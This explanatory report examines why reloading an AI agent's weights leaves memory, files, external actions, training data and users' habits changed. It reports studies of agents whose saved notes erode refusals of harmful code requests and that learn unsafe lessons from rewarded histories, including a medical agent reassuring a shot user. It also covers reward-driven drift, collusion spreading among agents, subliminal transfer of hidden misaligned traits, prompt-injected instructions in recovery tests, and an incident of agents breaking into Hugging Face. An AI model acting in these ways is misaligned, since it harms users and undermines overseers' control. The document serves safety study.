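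These rules limit the total change, because manufacturers compare each version with the unmodified device. If each update could instead lose one percentage point of sensitivity relative to the last, ten updates could lose ten points. Companies also bring many new devices to market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing device, and the statute lets them use only the version of that device that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. But a manufacturer can seek authorisation for a modified device with a new plan, so no single plan limits change over a product's whole life.

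The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes in a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The binding provision, *Article 43.4* (reproduced by myctrl.tools), also requires the technical documentation to describe these changes.

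In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, expects the Act's rules for high-risk systems to apply from late 2027 or 2028. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026 delayed these rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the regulation's changes to the Act.

Neither the recital nor the article sets a numerical limit on change. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A broad definition allows more updates without a new assessment, but the provider has more to assess at the start.

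Limits on individual systems also do not guarantee that they stay safe in combination. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm after the operation. An update that follows the first system's plan makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm thresholds were set for the old estimates, so the second system may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

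CERRE notes that general-purpose systems such as chatbots usually have no initial conformity assessment that defines an intended purpose. If a provider gives a chatbot the ability to plan and use outside tools, the regulator has no assessed version to measure the change against.

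## What restoring the weights leaves unchanged

Suppose an online shop uses a language-model agent to serve customers. The agent keeps notes between conversations, edits its own instructions and writes small programs for repeated jobs. It can also change customer records, issue refunds and send email. Its developers fine-tune it every week on recent conversations. After three months they notice that it gives a refund to almost anyone who asks, so they reload the weights from the end of the first month.

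The weights are now exactly what they were, but the agent has changed many other things in the meantime.

| What has changed since the checkpoint | After the developers reload the old weights | What would deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, such as "refunds earn high ratings" | The old model reads them in its next conversation | Restoring or editing the notes |
| Instructions and programs the agent wrote | The agent goes on using them | Restoring the earlier files |
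| Customer records and account settings | They stay as the agent left them | A backup, or a reverse change to each record |
| Refunds and emails | Customers still have them | Requests for repayment, and corrections |
| Transcripts of its conversations | They stay in the company's datasets | Finding and deleting them |
| Copies of the later weights | They go on running elsewhere | Action by whoever holds each copy |
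| Models trained on the transcripts | They keep whatever they learned | Testing each one, and perhaps retraining it |
| Customers' habits | Customers still expect refunds | Notice and time |

The notes, instructions and programs are part of the agent's state, so a full checkpoint would include them. Everything further down the table is outside the agent. Many agents in use never change their weights, so reloading the weights has no effect on them.

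Few systems are equipped to roll back more than their weights. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offer any rollback mechanism.

### Drift with frozen weights

An agent that adds notes or past results to its prompt can change its behaviour without any training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent fixed software bugs for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had worked. Adding these strategies to its prompt lowered its refusal rate for harmful code requests from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of those requests that succeeded from 0.6% to 20.6%.

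Deleting the strategies would bring the old behaviour back, since nothing else had changed. It is less clear what in the strategies weakened the refusals, because the comparison was with an empty memory. Any long text about solving coding problems might make a model more likely to write code. Notes of the same length from another source would have been a useful control.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its own successes. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance in which one kind of action had earned good feedback, then gave seven models a new case in which that action was wrong. The models made an unsafe choice 71.8% of the time on average, but never did so without a history. In one case, a medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves,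 the study doesn't measure how often agents build such misleading memories on their own.

In another test, an agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds of simulated customer service. The safety of its answers to ten test queries stayed about the same until round 60, then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The collapse would presumably come at a different round in other runs, but a developer who had watched this agent for 50 rounds would have seen no warning.

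Restoring an agent's weights doesn't delete the programs it has saved to disk, and these can carry a fault into a new setting. Shao and colleagues gave eight models pairs of similar tasks. In one pair, the agent had to unpack an ordinary archive and then one that might contain a malicious file path. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the saved program was vulnerable or because the agent used a sound program carelessly. A model that wrote fresh code for the second task might have made the same mistakes, so the figure doesn't show how much the reuse added.

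The order in which an agent calls its model matters too. Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to improve an agent's coding workflow over 20 iterations. The best version made three separate attempts at each task and chose among them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. If the three attempts were independent and the agent refused only when all three did, the rate would be 0.363³, or 4.8%. Attempts at the same request are not independent, so the close match may be luck. Still, the calculation shows that an agent can refuse far less often even if each call to its model is as likely to refuse as before.

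Shao and colleagues also tried telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of the loss. Erasing the memory would recover the rest, but would also delete everything useful the agent had written down.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied drift caused by an agent's record of its own rewards. Its agents solved mathematics problems either directly, which deducted 0.2 from their reward, or with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore increases the expected reward on hard problems if it raises accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, but on easy problems it must raise accuracy by more than about 42 points. The agents were given a series of easy problems, with the results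 added to the prompt, and then hard ones.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, no history | After five rounds | Accuracy, no history | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on preferred answers | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

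The two models with extra training to use the tool lost the most, and Han and colleagues conclude that such training can make the decline worse. Tool use fell sharply and fairly steadily, but accuracy moved by almost ten points between some neighbouring rounds, so the models' final ranking means little. Skipping a tool is also a mild form of misalignment. It was the right choice on the easy problems, but the agents wrongly carried it over to the hard ones.

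In a second experiment, eight agents chose in each round whether to collude. Colluders gained if enough of them joined in and otherwise lost, and every agent saw all the results. Collusion spread over three rounds when two or four colluders were enough, but often fell to almost nothing when six or eight were needed. Early luck explains much of this difference. If each agent colludes with probability 36%, independently of the others, at least four of the eight will do so 31% of the time, but at least six only 3% of the time. The first result then affects what the agents expect of one another, much as the first draws in an urn model affect later draws.

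Han and colleagues describe current alignment training as a limited defence, but one of their experiments is more encouraging. Eight agents bargained over a number, some told to raise it and others to lower it. Agents trained to keep to their roles rarely broke them in any of the six rounds, while untrained agents broke theirs more often as the rounds went on.

### Whether this drift settles down

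Other measurements suggest that drift within a conversation stops growing. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) gave models a passage to rewrite under fixed rules, such as a formal tone and exactly three bullet points, and then made requests that increasingly conflicted with the rules. They measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of GPT-4.1 at each of eight turns. The divergence fluctuated around a level that differed between models, without runaway growth. In simulated conversations about shopping and flights, reminding the model of its goal at two points lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12%.

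Dongre and colleagues explain this with a pull back towards an equilibrium, similar to the pull towards a reference model that bounds drift in training. To test it, they fitted the equation

change in D = a + bD,

where D is the divergence at one turn. A negative b means that high values tend to fall, and the equilibrium is then −a/b. For LLaMA-3.1-70B without reminders, b was −1.05 and the equilibrium 14.8.

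However, independent random numbers around a fixed average would also give a slope close to −1. In that case, nothing would have accumulated over the eight turns, but the slope would not be evidence of a pull toward equilibrium that would last for hundreds of turns. For LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders, b was −2.44. Under the fitted equation, every deviation then changes sign and grows by 44% at the next turn, so there is no stable equilibrium. For the 70B model, reminders raised the estimated equilibrium from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent fall.

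Different models disagree from the start, so a constant gap between LLaMA and GPT-4.1 doesn't show that LLaMA still behaves as it did at the first turn. Comparing LLaMA with a copy given only the original instructions would measure any change more directly.

The findings conflict less than they seem to. Nothing in Dongre and colleagues' conversations rewarded the model for departing from its goal, while the agents in the other two studies saw evidence that departing was beneficial. An eight-turn test would also have missed a collapse at round 60.

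Ziegler (2026), in *When Regulation Has Memory*, reports hysteresis in a simulated agent, but the simulation contains no language model. The agent's state is a list of 16 complex numbers subject to random disturbances. A controller adjusts the strength of its corrections, called the gain, to keep the state's entropy at a target. Ziegler raised the target from 0.15 to 0.45 and lowered it back to 0.15 over 30,000 steps, without resetting anything at the turning point. Across most of the range, the gain at a given target was lower on the way down than on the way up.

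This may be delay rather than lasting hysteresis. Apart from a term for how fast the entropy is changing, the gain moves at each step by only 0.0002 times the error. With an error of 0.1, the gain would shift by only 0.3 over all 15,000 steps of the rise. In the double well, w had time to settle after each change in h and still did not return. Holding the target at each value until the gain stopped moving would show whether the same is true here. Even a delay matters in practice, because an operator who restores an agent's old target may have to wait before its old behaviour returns.

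### Restoring a state and compensating for an action

Changes an agent makes outside itself need different treatment. If the agent deletes a customer's record, the operator can return the database to its earlier state by restoring the record from a backup. But if the agent sends the customer a wrong message, the operator can only compensate by sending a correction, because the customer will still have read the first message.

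*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. An operator can always restore the agent's knowledge to an earlier point by deleting the later part of its context, but whether a change in the world can be undone depends on the action that caused it.

Database engineers have worked with compensation since 1987, when Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, a long transaction made of steps that each have a compensating step. Suppose an agent books a flight, then a hotel, and then fails to get a ticket for the event. It cancels the hotel and then the flight. If the airline keeps a €50 fee, the traveller ends up with no bookings and €50 less than before.

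According to *POLAR* (2026), the SagaLLM system prepares compensating actions when it plans an agent's work, while STRATUS uses a separate undo agent that records executed actions and reverses them if the situation gets worse. Both depend on having the right compensating actions, and some actions have no adequate one. Restoring weights does not undo the harm OpenAI's agents caused when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, in July 2026.

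Restoring a backup can also do damage. If the agent has changed 40 records since midnight and the staff have changed 300, restoring the midnight copy of the database removes all 340 changes. Undoing only the agent's 40 requires a log of who changed what. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the notes that led to it. If the operator later finds that one note was false, they can use the links to get a limited list of effects to compensate for.

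Some records should survive a rollback. Suppose an agent pays a supplier and then crashes, and its operator restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent finds the payment on its task list and pays again. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes ACRFence, a system that keeps a record of irreversible effects outside the checkpoint so that a restored agent does not repeat them.

Whether an action is reversible can depend on who tries to reverse it and when. *Can You Undo It?* points out that the standard labels for agents' tools can mark a tool as destructive but can't specify how to reverse its action, who has the authority to do so, how much it costs, or how long the option lasts. If a deleted file stays in a recycle bin for 30 days, it can be recovered on day 29 but not on day 31, even if the agent does nothing in between.

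### Irreversible writes

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) defines irreversible writes for agents. A write is any operation that changes something outside the agent. It is irreversible if, at the time of recovery, the agent has no operation that restores the state just before the write using only the information it has then.

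This combines two of the earlier senses of "irreversible", the loss of information and the lack of a permitted way back. Suppose the agent replaces a customer's delivery address. If the agent read the old address first and still has it in its history, it can restore that address. If it never read the old address, the change is irreversible for the agent, though an administrator with a backup could reverse it. An agent can therefore make some of its mistakes reversible by reading and logging values before overwriting them.

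El Hamraoui and colleagues distinguish three cases of an agent straying from its task. If the agent has only read things and the cause was a passing error, deleting the later part of its message history is enough. If the cause is still there, such as an email containing a malicious instruction, the agent will encounter it again after the rollback and needs a warning. If the agent has written anything, resetting its history does not undo what it wrote.

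In one study, researchers trained a small model with 2 billion parameters to examine an agent's steps one by one, working backwards from the step that another system flags as the likely start of the trouble. The model then either rolls the history back or calls a human. The researchers tested it on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and payments, after inserting a malicious instruction that diverted the agent.

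| Main agent and cause of the drift | No drift | Drift, no recovery | Small trained model | Main agent's own model in the recovery role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, passing cause | 35.3% | 0% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, lasting cause | 42.5% | 0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, lasting cause | 20.0% | 0% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

The figures are success rates on the original tasks. Recovery clearly helped. Without its special training, the small model rescued none of the tasks the researchers tried it on. Smaller differences are unreliable because GPT-4o without any drift scored 35.3% in one set of runs and 42.5% in another. That gap is as large as the one between the small model's score and the score without drift.

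None of these tests included a write. The system currently hands every case involving a write to a human, and El Hamraoui and colleagues leave the reversal of writes to future work. The small model does sort writes into reversible and irreversible ones, but only another language model checked its answers. Training raised the score for this step from 0.72 to 0.78, though the researchers note that the judge might miss an undo operation that the small model invented. An error here could lose money, because an agent that wrongly believes it can undo a payment has less reason to stop and ask.

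Even when a rollback restores both the agent and its surroundings, someone still has to decide what the agent should remember. It may repeat the mistake if it forgets everything, but some of its memories will be false if it keeps them all. Suppose an agent creates a folder and damages some files with an export tool, and its operator then restores the files and removes the folder. The lesson that the tool damages files is still true, but the note that the folder exists is not. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) therefore separates lessons from claims about the present state. *Planarian* (2026) adds that a rollback has to keep the agent's context consistent with both its own machine and the remote services it has changed.

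### Traits that pass to other models

The transcripts in the shop's datasets may be used to train other models. Such data can narrow what later models produce, as in model collapse. It can also pass on a specific trait that nobody can see in the text, which Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025. They told a model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of random numbers, and filtered out any answer with a visible trace of the preference. A copy of the original model trained on the remaining numbers also came to favour owls. The effect also occurred when the data was computer code or written reasoning, and when the trait was misalignment.

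Their explanation requires the two models to start from the same weights. Suppose acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by u, and let g be the gradient of one of its unrelated outputs. That output changes by about g·u. If a student with the same starting weights takes a small step to copy the change, its weights move by α(g·u)g, where α is the step size. The component of this step in the direction of u is proportional to (g·u)², which is never negative. So copying any output either moves the student towards the teacher along u or doesn't move it along u at all.

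For example, suppose a teacher and a student each have two weights that start at 0. The unrelated output is the sum of the weights, and the trait depends only on the first weight. The teacher acquires the trait when its first weight rises to 0.1, which also raises its sum to 0.1. Training the student to match that sum by gradient descent raises each of its weights to 0.05, so it acquires half the trait. In a network with a different starting point, the trait might depend on the difference between the two weights. The same training would leave that difference at zero, and the student would not acquire the trait.

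Later experiments confirm the effect but show that it varies by model and by trait. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) extended it to politicians and chess moves. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a model trained on ordinary numbers. But Qwen became less likely to name some animals after training on numbers from teachers that favoured them, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect.

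A simple classifier could barely tell the number lists of a teacher with a preference from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where guessing gives 0.5. A filter that looks at one list at a time would therefore remove very little, but a slight difference in how often numbers occur could still add up over the 10,000 lists each student trained on.

Shared starting weights help subliminal learning a great deal but are not strictly necessary for it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small language models that differ in controlled ways and counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

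| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students that beat every control | Typical gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the rates in the last two rows are far above chance. In a second family of models, sharing the pre-training data mattered at least as much as sharing the starting weights. Other tests found less transfer between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports much weaker transfer across models than within one, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between OLMo and Qwen for three animals.

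Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from LoRA, a common method that trains a small removable module, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer with full training in one small model, so the paper's title is too strong. Its finding that the trait depends on the prompt is more useful to developers. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher named wolves up to 50.4% of the time when the prompt began with the same standard instructions as in training. Without any such instructions, the rate never exceeded 13.1%, compared with 8.9% before training. A test without those instructions would have missed most of the trait, just as tests can miss hidden triggers that survive safety training.

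Deleting the shop's openly biased transcripts would therefore not make the rest safe to train on. The risk is greatest for models with the same base as the agent, which probably include the company's own next version. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to detect and block such a trait without knowing what it is, but its experiments cover only one model, and the method assumes the trait appears consistently across tasks. A more basic precaution is to record which model produced each piece of training data, so that developers can find the affected models after a rollback.

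### Users who have adapted

People also adjust to a model. They learn which requests work, build routines around its answers and sometimes grow attached to it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the models ChatGPT users could choose. Many users objected, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they missed its manner and described the change as a personal loss. Within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people relied on in their work.

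OpenAI could reverse its decision quickly because it still had the weights, but it could not have returned its users to the way they were before GPT-4o, which had by then been in ChatGPT for over a year. The April 2025 rollback was easier in this respect because the update it removed had been out for only a few days. The August complaints came from people who chose to speak up, so they don't show how many users had adapted to GPT-4o or how strongly.

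The longer a changed model stays in use, the more a rollback feels like a new change to its users. Customers who have had three months of easy refunds will find the shop's restored agent stricter. Some will have bought things assuming they could return them, and restoring the checkpoint from the first month will not help with those purchases.
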